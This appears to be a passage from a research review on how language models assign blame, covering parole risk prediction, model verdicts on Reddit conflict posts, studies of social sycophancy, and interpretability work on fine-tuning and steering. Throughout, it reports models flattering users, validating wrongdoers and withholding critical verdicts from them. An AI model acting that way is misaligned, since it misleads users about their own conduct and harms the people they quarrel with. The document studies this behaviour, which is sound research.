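A parole board has to predict the risk that a prisoner will offend again. Often it also has to judge desert, meaning whether the prisoner has been punished as much as he deserves for what he did. The two can support opposite decisions. A man of 70 who committed a murder at 25 may be very unlikely to kill again, yet many people would say he doesn't deserve release. A young car thief may have served all the time he deserves and still be likely to steal another car.

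New York's parole board seems to weigh the original crime heavily. In *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, Heller, Green and colleagues examined transcripts of interviews after which the board refused parole. Most of the prisoners showed significant evidence of rehabilitation, but the board based its refusal at least partly on the original crime in 90% of the sampled interviews. It often cited the crime even when COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, rated the prisoner as low risk. UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023) reports that an algorithm predicted very similar risks for people whom a board released and people whom it refused. A focus on the original crime may explain this, but boards may also just be bad at judging risk.

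*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compares recommendations by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with judicial decisions in 150 parole cases involving sexual, drug and violent offences. The models matched the human decision in 56% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. The study reports a "consistent rehabilitative bias" in their recommendations. This suggests that the models were more lenient than the human decision-makers, since giving more weight to rehabilitation usually favours release, but the phrase doesn't establish how many more prisoners they would have released.

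Agreement of 56% to 68% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the humans said yes. Tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Parole in Perspective*, South Carolina granted parole to 4% of applicants in 2024, so a program that always refused would have agreed with its board 96% of the time. Wyoming's most recent rate was 76%, so a model that released half of all applicants would seem harsh there and very lenient in South Carolina.

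The comparison also depends on which professionals are chosen. *Rehabilitation vs Risk*, a study of 306 Israeli cases, found that rehabilitation factors were enough to predict the rehabilitation authority's recommendations to the parole board. A model biased towards rehabilitation might therefore look lenient compared with a parole board but ordinary compared with such an authority.

Another pilot study suggests the opposite. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), experts and models assessed invented offenders using the HCR-20, a structured guide to judging the risk of violence. The models consistently gave higher risk scores than the experts. The models emphasised an offender's history and often recommended more intensive supervision, while the experts gave more attention to recent improvement and the potential for change.

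The two pilots used different cases and both are preliminary, so their results may conflict by chance. Their tasks also differ: the HCR-20 assesses risk, and an old offence is relevant evidence of risk, while a parole recommendation leaves more room for giving someone a chance. A model could rate a prisoner as fairly dangerous and still recommend releasing him to a treatment programme. But if the risk study's results hold up, models may give too little credit for reform when asked for a risk score.

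The most impressive result for models concerns risk alone. Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, gave seven models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to predict whether each person would be arrested again. Without being trained on arrest outcomes for this task, GPT-5 did better than an actuarial model, which calculates risk statistically from recorded facts. The actuarial model had learned from about 4,000 cases, with 91 administrative variables for each. For seventy years, studies have found that actuarial methods predict better than expert judgment.

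The comparison was with a statistical model and covered only risk, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 is harsher or more lenient than a parole board. Even an accurate prediction doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. If GPT-5 puts a woman's chance of rearrest at 20%, one board may release her and another may not. No one can check such predictions for people who stay in prison, because they have no chance to be rearrested. Rearrest also depends partly on where the police look for crime.

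GPT-5's stated reasons also didn't reliably explain its predictions. It might attribute a high risk score to a man's lack of remorse even though a more remorseful statement wouldn't have changed the score. Human reasons can be just as misleading. The federal judges wrote about precedent and left out the defendant's character. But a prisoner denied parole needs to know what to do differently before the next hearing, and a false reason could lead him to change the wrong thing.

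Prisoners can do little to change some risk scores. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a "moderate risk"* (2025) describes Calvin Alexander, who was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence in Louisiana on drug charges. To earn a parole hearing, he had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Then a new state law made parole depend on an algorithm's risk score. The algorithm, which isn't a language model, rated him a moderate risk, and he lost his chance of a hearing.

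## Verdicts on real conflicts described by users

The defendants, patients and whistleblowers in the earlier experiments were third parties, but when someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the person who may be at fault is usually the user. The strongest evidence that models are lenient comes from this situation, and most of it relies on a single Reddit forum.

### The forum and its voters

On "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict they were part of and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users comment with one of five verdicts: only the narrator is at fault, only the other party is, both are, nobody is, or the story leaves out too much to tell. Readers vote the comments up or down, and the verdict in the highest-scoring comment becomes official.

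*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) examines 10,826 posts. The official verdict blamed only the other party in 76.4% of them and only the narrator in 17%. Most narrators may have been in the right, but voters hear only one side, so some may have avoided blame by telling the story well.

The official verdict is also just one popular comment, and it can hide a large minority who disagreed. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) links commenters' judgments of a narrator to whether they share the narrator's gender or are close in age. The votes therefore can't establish who was really at fault, but unlike vignettes, they show how a large crowd reacts to real quarrels described at length by someone with a stake in the verdict.

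### Seven models and 10,826 quarrels

Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models the posts and the forum's own definitions of the verdicts, and asked each model for a verdict and a paragraph of reasons. They chose posts from late 2022 and early 2023 to avoid, as far as they could, any that were in the models' training data.

| | Only the other party at fault | Only the narrator at fault | Any other verdict |
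|---|---|---|---|
| Redditors | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 31% | 13% |
| Gemma 7B | 61% | 15% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 6% | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79% | 20% |

Some of these models were more lenient toward narrators than Redditors were, and others were harsher. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 blamed narrators less often than Redditors did. GPT-3.5, Gemma and Mistral blamed the narrator, alone or together with the other party, in about 40% of posts, roughly twice the Redditors' rate, and Llama 2 did so in 84%. These results are weak evidence about current chatbots, because all seven models are now old and the last three in the table are small, but they do show that not every language model goes easy on narrators.

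GPT-4's totals look similar to the human totals, but its verdicts on individual posts often differed from the forum's. Its agreement with the official verdicts was the highest of the seven, but only 0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Its verdicts were much more consistent with each other when it judged the same posts again (0.85), so chance variation between runs explains only a little of the disagreement with the forum.

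The models and Reddit users also gave different reasons for their verdicts. In one post, a woman's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asks her to go into a shop and buy an emergency contraceptive pill. The woman refuses and tells her to do it herself. The top comment on Reddit called this "dangerously stupid" because a possible pregnancy is the wrong time for a lesson in confidence. Most of the models overlooked the possible pregnancy and weighed the sister's anxiety against the value of independence. The models reached four different verdicts between them.

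Across all the posts, models cited fairness more often than Redditors did, and people's feelings less often. GPT-4 cleared the narrator 15% more often when it cited fairness, while Redditors, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude all cleared the narrator much less often when they cited feelings. A judge who thinks mainly about fairness may therefore let off people who were within their rights but hurt somebody. These are only correlations, though, and a model may well generate reasons that fit its verdict.

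### Posts where voters blamed the narrator

The best-known figure on leniency comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 2,000 posts whose narrators the forum had found at fault. On average, the models affirmed the narrator's actions in 51% of cases.

Some of this apparent leniency comes from the choice of posts. The human rate of affirmation is zero by design, so a model can only differ from people by being more lenient. Suppose voters blame 20 out of 100 narrators, and a model also blames 20, but only 10 of the same ones. The model clears 50% of the narrators whom voters blamed, but it also blames 10 whom voters cleared, so it is no more lenient overall.

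Two other results from the same study are harder to explain this way. On general requests for advice, which the researchers hadn't selected by verdict, people affirmed the asker's action 39% of the time and models did so 48% more on average. Models also affirmed 47% of statements describing problematic acts, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The result for the forum posts also held when Cheng and colleagues replaced Reddit's verdicts with those of paid online participants. So models probably affirm users more than people would, but 51% is a poor measure of the difference.

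### What an affirming answer does to the user

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect the people who receive them, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which the forum had blamed the narrator, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to affirm users or not to.

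The table shows the difference that affirmation made to two ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in having been right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

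Repair meant steps such as apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effect was smallest for participants' own conflicts, where they knew the whole history and had presumably made up their minds. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

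A friendlier tone didn't change the effect on either rating, and neither did telling people the reply came from an AI. Participants rated affirming replies as better, trusted the source more and were more inclined to return to it. Some described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why users felt less need to make amends.

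The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so the difference may be due as much to criticism making people readier to apologise as to affirmation making them less ready. They also measured intentions, not whether anyone later made peace. If affirmation does prevent apologies, it also harms the other party, because there is no remorse to credit when a chatbot has persuaded the wrongdoer that she has nothing to be sorry for.

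### The same quarrel from the other side

A model that clears a narrator whom voters blamed may have different moral standards, or it may favour whoever is telling the story. To separate these explanations, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had models judge both sides of the same quarrel.

ELEPHANT tests for social sycophancy, which its designers define as protecting the user's self-image too much. Three of its four measures concern the manner of a reply. The table shows how much more often each measured behavior appeared in replies from 11 models than in those from the forum's top commenters, on posts where voters had blamed the narrator.

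| Measure | What counts | Models minus people |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Telling narrators that their feelings or views are valid | +50 points |
| Indirectness | Hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance | +57 points |
| Framing | Accepting the narrator's assumptions without question | +34 points |

None of these is a judgment of blame, since a good friend might say "I can see why you were angry" and then tell you that you owe your brother an apology. The top comments on this forum are also a blunt standard of comparison.

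The fourth measure, which Cheng and colleagues call moral sycophancy, does concern blame. They took 1,591 posts in which voters had cleared the narrator and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one from the point of view of the person at fault. In one post, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Models had to answer only whether the narrator of each version was at fault. A model with consistent standards, even unusual ones, should side with the same person both times. Gemini did so here, clearing the daughter and blaming the mother, while GPT-4o cleared both.

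On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the smallest Llama model. Clearing both narrators is much better evidence of partiality than the 51%, because different moral standards can't easily explain it.

However, the models couldn't answer that nobody was at fault, so they could express that verdict only by clearing both narrators. The score also counts only cases where a model clears both narrators, so a model that blamed every narrator would get a perfect score of zero. Llama 2 came close to blaming every narrator in the older study.

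The two versions don't always contain the same facts, either. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives an example in which a 15-year-old is angry that their mother left "to get drinks at a sports bar" without making dinner. In the mother's version, the outing is "a much-needed night with my coworkers". Many people who read only one version might side with its narrator. Cheng and colleagues assume that people would side with only one party, but forum users clear about three in four narrators, so they may favor whoever tells the story too. The flipped stories show that models are inconsistent, but they don't show how much more inconsistent models are than people.

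Models that reason before answering may do better. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang's five-week audit of the test, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 sided with both narrators less often.

### When the narrator is somebody else

A model may side with a user because its verdict follows a one-sided account, whoever the account is about, or because it identifies the user's fault but withholds that judgment from them. Changing who the account is about helps to distinguish these causes.

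Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, presented 200 posts from the forum to seven models in two ways. First they asked each model to comment on the narrator's actions as if the narrator were a stranger, using five wordings and taking the majority verdict. Then they sent the same post with no instructions, as a user's own message.

While on jury duty, one narrator recognised the defendant as someone who "used to be a huge jerk" in college. He kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors to convict, and the defendant was sentenced to 18 years. Asked about the narrator as a stranger, a model called his conduct highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the narrator seemed to be the user, it remarked that the encounter must have been surprising and that it might have been better to disclose the connection.

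The table gives the results for three of the models. The last column follows from the published rates.

| Model | Found the stranger in the wrong | Withheld that verdict when the stranger was the user | Found the user in the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 27.7% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 40.6% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 46.3% | 47.5% |

Changes in the other direction were rare. These models readily found fault with strangers, so lax standards don't explain their leniency towards users. A reply that only sympathised counted as not finding the user in the wrong, so the models often withheld criticism without defending what the user had done.

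Part of the difference may come from the instructions, because only the first version asked for an evaluation. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only the instructions, for example by leaving out the request for a verdict, 1,715 verdicts moved from blaming the narrator to clearing them and 395 moved the other way.

In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the users' messages in the third person and kept the instructions the same. On posts where voters had blamed the narrator, GPT-4o's validation then exceeded the human level by 32 points, down from 76. But its verdicts hardly changed. It sided with both narrators in 35% of pairs, down from 40%, and the rates for two Llama models changed by no more than four points.

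Telling a model that the wrongdoer is the user seems mostly to affect the criticism it offers unprompted. When a model has to give a verdict, it tends to side with the person whose account it has read, even if that person is a stranger. Telling a chatbot that the quarrel happened to "a friend" may therefore get a user a franker answer, but the chatbot will still have only one side of the story.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models judge 2,939 newer posts. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of the verdicts. Trivial edits, such as a different location, changed 7.5%, no more than one would expect from asking the same question again. In the third-person versions, the models were less likely to blame just one person, whether the narrator or the other party, and more likely to say that both or neither were at fault.

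*What Did They Mean?* (2026), a much smaller study of ambiguous social situations, also found that the narrator's position matters. Models aligned with the narrator in four of nine answers to first-person stories about teachers and students, and in none of nine when the stories were in the third person.

### Adding one sentence

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added single sentences that a real user might include, some meant to make the narrator look worse and others better.

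| Added sentence | Effect on the models' verdicts |
|---|---|
| "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | More blame for the narrator (up 4.3 points, the largest shift) |
| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | More blame for the narrator |
| "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | More blame for the narrator (up 1.9 points) |
| "They've done this kind of thing before" | More blame for the other party |

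In the second sentence, the narrator admits to a pattern, and blaming them more for it is reasonable because a repeated lapse is harder to excuse as a bad day. In the last sentence, the narrator accuses the other party of a pattern. Nobody can check this accusation, and unlike the admission, it doesn't go against the narrator's own interest. It worked best of the sentences meant to help the narrator.

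The third sentence had the opposite of its intended effect. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault when the post ended with a question, but three blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and Claude called him "paternalistic". A model that just agreed with its user would have accepted his word. Perhaps the models treated his confidence as a sign that he wouldn't consider her side, much as people count a missing apology against a wrongdoer.

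Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that adding self-critical lines such as "I feel like I messed up here" pushed verdicts towards blaming the narrator, and they suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest disclosure. Some simulated jurors in JuryBench likewise treated remorse as an admission. Narrators would therefore be most likely to be cleared if they sounded neither guilty nor defensive.

These effects are small. The added sentences changed 10.8% of verdicts, compared with 8.3% when the researchers repeated the question. No people judged the altered stories, so it is unknown whether they would have reacted more or less strongly than the models.

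### Lonely users

Telling a model about the user's mood has a larger effect than any of these sentences. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment after telling the models that the user had recently been feeling lonely, distressed, angry, sad, content, optimistic or happy, which is similar to what a chatbot might remember from earlier conversations. The mood had nothing to do with the quarrel, but the models withheld even more of their critical verdicts. The average increase was 12.9 percentage points for lonely users, 10.3 for distressed ones and 7.8 for happy ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was between 17 and 25 points, depending on the mood.

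Happiness had this effect too, so pity can't fully explain it. Any mention of feelings may make a model treat the conversation as a request for support. Claude changed little when the user's mood was given as background, but the share of critical verdicts it withheld rose by 16 points when users said in the chat that they were distressed.

Emotion can therefore push a model's judgment in opposite directions. When Saim and Jiang added negative emotions to descriptions of conduct, models judged the conduct more harshly, but negative emotions in the user make models milder towards the user. A gentle reply to a distressed person may be right, and criticism could come later. But someone who is lonely because of how they treat their friends would be among the least likely to be told that their behaviour is the cause.

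### Chat apps and programming interfaces

Nearly all these figures come from programming interfaces, which developers' software uses to send text to a model. Most people use an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions, memory and other features. Klem and Peters ran part of ELEPHANT both ways with four models from 2026, collecting 57,000 responses. The table shows how often the replies were sycophantic, with the four measures combined.

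| Model | Programming interface | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Published research may therefore understate how indulgent three of the four products are. The ChatGPT app cleared both narrators in a flipped pair 24.2 percentage points more often than the same model did through its API. DeepSeek showed the reverse pattern, clearing both in 43% of pairs in its app and 82.3% through the API.

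Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's result may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. This explanation is hard to accept because the same company in the same country provides both versions. Hidden instructions in the app seem more likely, but the study can't identify the cause. A fall in double acquittals could also mean that the app blames both narrators more often, which would make it harsher but not more consistent.

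### Who benefits

This leniency benefits wrongdoers who tell the story themselves. Training that rewards answers people like probably encourages it, but the model also has only the narrator's version to go on. If the convicted man's brother, rather than the juror, had described that trial to a chatbot, the model would probably have condemned the juror as readily as it did when he was a stranger. On this forum, clearing the narrator usually means blaming the other person, so a model that is too lenient towards its users will often be too harsh on the people they complain about.

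## What training stages and model internals show

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. In instruction training, developers fine-tune the model on example requests with good answers. In preference training, they fine-tune it further on pairs of answers, so that it produces more answers like the ones that people, or models standing in for people, preferred. Many developers add a last stage that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, such as maths problems.

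If a model becomes harsher or more lenient from one stage to the next, the training in between probably caused the change. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity while it answers and see whether its judgment changes. Companies rarely give outsiders the access that either method needs, so most of this research uses small models that anyone can download.

### Intention before and after fine-tuning

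Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call bad side effects intentional and good ones unintentional. They used 80 short stories, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Base and fine-tuned versions of each model rated how intentional the side effect was on a scale from 0 to 10, 283 times per story.

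| | Bad side effects | Good side effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama 8B, base → fine-tuned | 5.59 → 8.15 | 5.35 → 6.55 | 0.24 → 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 → 8.06 | 3.55 → 6.39 | 0.06 → 1.67 |
| Gemma 9B | 4.76 → 9.92 | 4.25 → 6.09 | 0.51 → 3.83 |
| Gemma 27B | 4.83 → 9.83 | 4.44 → 3.76 | 0.39 → 6.07 |

(The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The human ratings come from an earlier study, in which 22 people judged 20 of the stories.)

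The base models rated good and bad side effects as about equally intentional. After fine-tuning, every model rated the bad ones as more intentional, including two smaller models that aren't in the table. The gap was about half as large as in humans for Llama and Mistral, and nearly twice as large for the largest Gemma.

All four fine-tuned models in the table also rated the bad side effects as more intentional than people did. This could make them harsher towards someone like Bill, because people blame intentional harm more. But Raimondi and colleagues asked only about intention, so any effect on blame is an inference.

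The base models' ratings are hard to interpret. A base model continues text and isn't trained to answer questions, so its ratings may have had little to do with the story, which would also produce a gap near zero. Every story involved a side effect that the person foresaw. Adding obvious accidents and deliberate attacks would have shown whether the base models could tell the two apart. Raimondi and colleagues suspect that the asymmetry was already latent in the base models and that fine-tuning amplified it. Fine-tuning clearly changed the answers, but the models may have learned the underlying distinction from human text.

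### Copying activity from the base model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers for every word, changes it and passes it on. These numbers are the model's activations. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another to see what depends on them. Raimondi and colleagues did it like this:

1. They gave the base model a story and recorded its activations at one layer, such as the fifteenth.
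2. They gave the fine-tuned model the same story.
3. At the fifteenth layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's.
4. The remaining layers of the fine-tuned model worked from the replacement and produced a rating.
5. They did this for all 80 stories, calculated the gap between bad and good side effects, and started again with another layer.

In the fine-tuned models, activations for good and bad side effects differed most in the middle and later layers. Patching the most effective single layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in the 9B Gemma. Layers near the middle worked well, such as layer 11 in Llama, 15 in Mistral and 19 in Gemma.

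This is causal evidence that the gap depends on something fine-tuning changed inside the models, but much weaker evidence that the bias sits in one layer. The first 15 layers affect the later ones only through the activations at layer 15, so replacing those activations undoes the effect of fine-tuning on all 15 layers at once. The patched model is in effect the lower half of the base model joined to the upper half of the fine-tuned one.

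Patching can also undo more than the Knobe effect. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the patched Llama did nearly as well as before, but Mistral's score fell from 56% to 46%, most of the way back to the base model's 43%. The published results also don't show how patching closed the gap between ratings of harmful and good side effects. The patched models may have become more lenient by rating harm as less intentional, or they may only have rated good side effects as more intentional.

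### When models begin to side with the narrator

Researchers usually attribute a chatbot's leniency towards its user to preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that flatter them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three small models whose developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage of training. They gave every checkpoint the ELEPHANT test of social sycophancy, which includes posts from "Am I the Asshole".

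In the table, "sycophantic replies" is an average of measures of validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's assumptions. "Clears both" is how often a model cleared both parties when given the same quarrel from each side.

| Model | Measure | Base | After instruction training | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | Sycophantic replies | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
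| | Clears both | 0.1% | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Sycophantic replies | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Clears both | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Sycophantic replies | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| | Clears both | 76.3% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The large increase in sycophantic replies came before preference training, which changed the average by no more than four points. Yang and colleagues found similar results on two other tests, which measure whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure and whether it agrees with a user's stated opinions. Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

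One part of social sycophancy was present before instruction training. On posts where voters had blamed the narrator, base models accepted the narrator's assumptions in 89% to 96% of their coherent replies, compared with 65% for people. They validated the narrator's feelings in only 14% to 20%, and instruction training raised this to between 59% and 74%. Base models may accept the narrator's version because they continue a text in keeping with how it began, while they seem to learn reassurance from examples of how an assistant talks.

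The average also hides some effects of preference training. It leaves out vague replies, which give no clear guidance, to narrators whom voters had blamed. Preference training made these replies more common by 18 points in OLMo and 16 in Tülu, but less common by 4 in SmolLM3. It also made OLMo validate these narrators more often but accept their assumptions less often.

The verdicts give limited evidence of how these models assign blame. Yang and colleagues warn that the base models gave almost the same one-word answer to every post, which explains why one almost never cleared both parties and another almost always did. The finished Tülu model also cleared 99.4% of the narrators whom voters had blamed, so it was hardly judging the stories, and its 99.7% rate of clearing both parties doesn't show that it favours whoever tells the story. SmolLM3 gives the clearest result. Preference training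 lowered its rate of clearing both parties by 24 points, and the final step, merging two versions of the model, reversed about half of that drop.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data responsible. They identified a pattern of activations associated with agreeing with the user and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. On average, instruction examples produced the pattern about as strongly as preference examples, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. The four datasets that produced the pattern most strongly were all used for instruction training.

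These results make it unlikely that preference training alone created the habit in these models, but they don't rule out human preferences as a cause. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers showed the sycophantic pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, so preference training did push towards sycophancy. It also came after instruction training, which had left little for it to add. Commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote a large share of the instruction examples. If human raters had rewarded those models for reassuring people, the small models could have picked up the habit by imitating them.

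### Steering towards anger

In activation steering, researchers push a model's own activations in a chosen direction instead of copying activations from another model. To find a direction for anger, for example, they can average the model's activations over angry text and subtract the average over other text. They then add some multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it is writing.

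In *Sparks of Rationality*, steering Qwen3 towards anger made it punish more harshly. In one of the legal stories, a car salesman called Dave sells a car with a hidden defect he knows about, and the customer later pays $1,000 to repair it. The model rated how far it agreed that Dave should be blamed and that his punishment should be severe.

When the researchers prompted Qwen3 to act angry, its written reasoning was calm in tone and described what an angry person would choose. When they steered the model instead, its reasoning took on an emotional tone. With extended reasoning switched off, the effect of steering on blame and punishment shrank, disappeared or even reversed in some models.

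The direction may not have controlled anger specifically. Agreeing was the harsh answer to both statements about Dave, so steering that made the model agree with anything would have produced the same result. When Yang and colleagues steered strongly along their sycophancy direction, models tended to answer "Agree" even when the user had disagreed with the claim. Anger steering also often made models recommend more public assistance for people in financial trouble, whereas angry people recommend less. *Sparks of Rationality* suggests that the direction may mix anger with moral outrage or compassion.

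Two other papers offer more reason to distrust the names researchers give to directions. According to *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), a direction for Kantian ethics, which judges acts by duties, had much the same effect as one for utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a direction for favourable judgment shifted evaluations of both moral and non-moral matters in all 14 models tested.

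Emotion also affects judgment in at least one large commercial model. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used its activations to find a direction for each emotion. The "loving" direction was active just before Claude replied to each of 12 emotional messages, including one from a user who had gone to a party instead of calling their mother on her birthday. Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering it away made it harsher. Indulgence and harshness towards a user therefore seem to depend partly on the same internal activity in this model.

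### A direction for forgiveness

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, computed a direction for forgiveness in the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B. They had the model answer under two opposing sets of instructions. One told it to favour second chances and restoring trust, and the other told it to stay cautious and remember past harm, even after an apology. The direction was the difference between the average activations under the two sets. They then added it to the model's activations while the model played games. In most of the games, the opponent had wronged the model or another player. GPT-4.1-mini rated how forgiving each answer sounded.

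Steering made the answers sound more forgiving in every game. But in three kinds of game, the model's choices became *less* forgiving:

- **Trust.** The model had $100 and could send any part of it to a partner. The money tripled on the way, and the partner decided how much to return. This partner had previously kept everything.
- **Costly punishment.** The other player had taken $15 more than a fair share. The model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15.
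- **Choosing a partner.** The model chose between a player who had usually returned a fair share and one who had usually kept everything, then decided how much to send.

In the trust game, the steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent around $30 as a careful first step. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and point out how much it could gain by investing. This may be because talking about forgiveness draws attention to the wrong. A model that writes about restoring trust has to treat the trust as broken, and may then act more cautiously than one that didn't dwell on the betrayal.

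Steering can change choices as well as words. When Sun and Zhang steered the same model towards altruism, the average amount it gave to a stranger rose from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, so a failure of the method does not fully explain the forgiveness result. That result comes from one small model, and another model both helped to select the answers that defined forgiveness and rated the results. Still, it is a reason to be careful about measuring mercy by tone, since a moderation model could reply warmly to a banned user's apology and still refuse the appeal.

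### Human text, training or rules against discrimination?

Models probably learn many of the distinctions they draw from human text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models already have separate internal patterns for the kinds of moral concern in moral foundations theory, and that later training modifies these patterns. However, a pattern that separates cruelty from disloyalty doesn't determine how severely a model will judge either.

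*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) provides causal evidence about the role of pretraining, though it did not test blame. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, on their own and each other's instruction data, then measured 32 biases, such as being swayed by how a question frames the options. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. This doesn't contradict the results on the Knobe effect, since pretraining may largely determine which biases a model can develop, while fine-tuning may determine how strongly they appear in its answers.

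Fine-tuning is the explanation with the most direct causal evidence, since the models' answers about intention and their replies to narrators both changed sharply after it. Yang and colleagues could trace most of the change in sycophantic replies to instruction training. Raimondi and colleagues compared only base models with finished ones, so they can't separate the effects of instruction training and preference training. Preference training does have an effect of its own, but the direction varies by model. It made SmolLM3 less likely to clear both parties and OLMo more likely to.

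Training against discrimination may make models lenient, for example towards the former drinker who needed a kidney, but this is still a conjecture. *Sparks of Rationality* offers a hint of support, using a story in which a professor accuses a student of adding to an exam after getting it back. The evidence is balanced, and the student is on academic probation. Anger makes people rely more on cues like the probation, but it did not reliably do so in the models. The researchers suggest that instruction and safety training may have weakened the models' reliance on stereotypes. They also suggest a simpler explanation for Qwen3, that it reasoned through the evidence every time, whatever its induced mood.

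## Content moderation and appeals against bans

A platform that receives a complaint about a harassing post may have to decide whether the post breaks a rule, how heavy the penalty should be and, if it bans the user, whether that user may return. Intention, apology and later conduct matter differently for each decision.

| Decision | The user's intention | An apology | Conduct since |
|---|---|---|---|
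| Does the post break a rule? | Settles some cases, such as a slur quoted in order to condemn it | Irrelevant, unless it helps to show what the user meant | Irrelevant |
| How heavy is the penalty? | A deliberate attack usually earns more than a careless joke | May reduce it | Usually too early to tell |
| May the user return? | Matters as a sign of what the user might do next | Matters if it is evidence of change | The most direct evidence |

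The studies that compare language models with people on the same posts cover only whether a post breaks a rule. Any conclusion drawn from them about penalties or returning users is an inference.

### Wrongful and missed removals

A stricter moderation threshold catches more posts that break the rules but also wrongly removes more that don't. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and several older classifiers on tweets. In every language tested, full automation would have either removed large amounts of harmless content or missed a substantial share of the hate speech.

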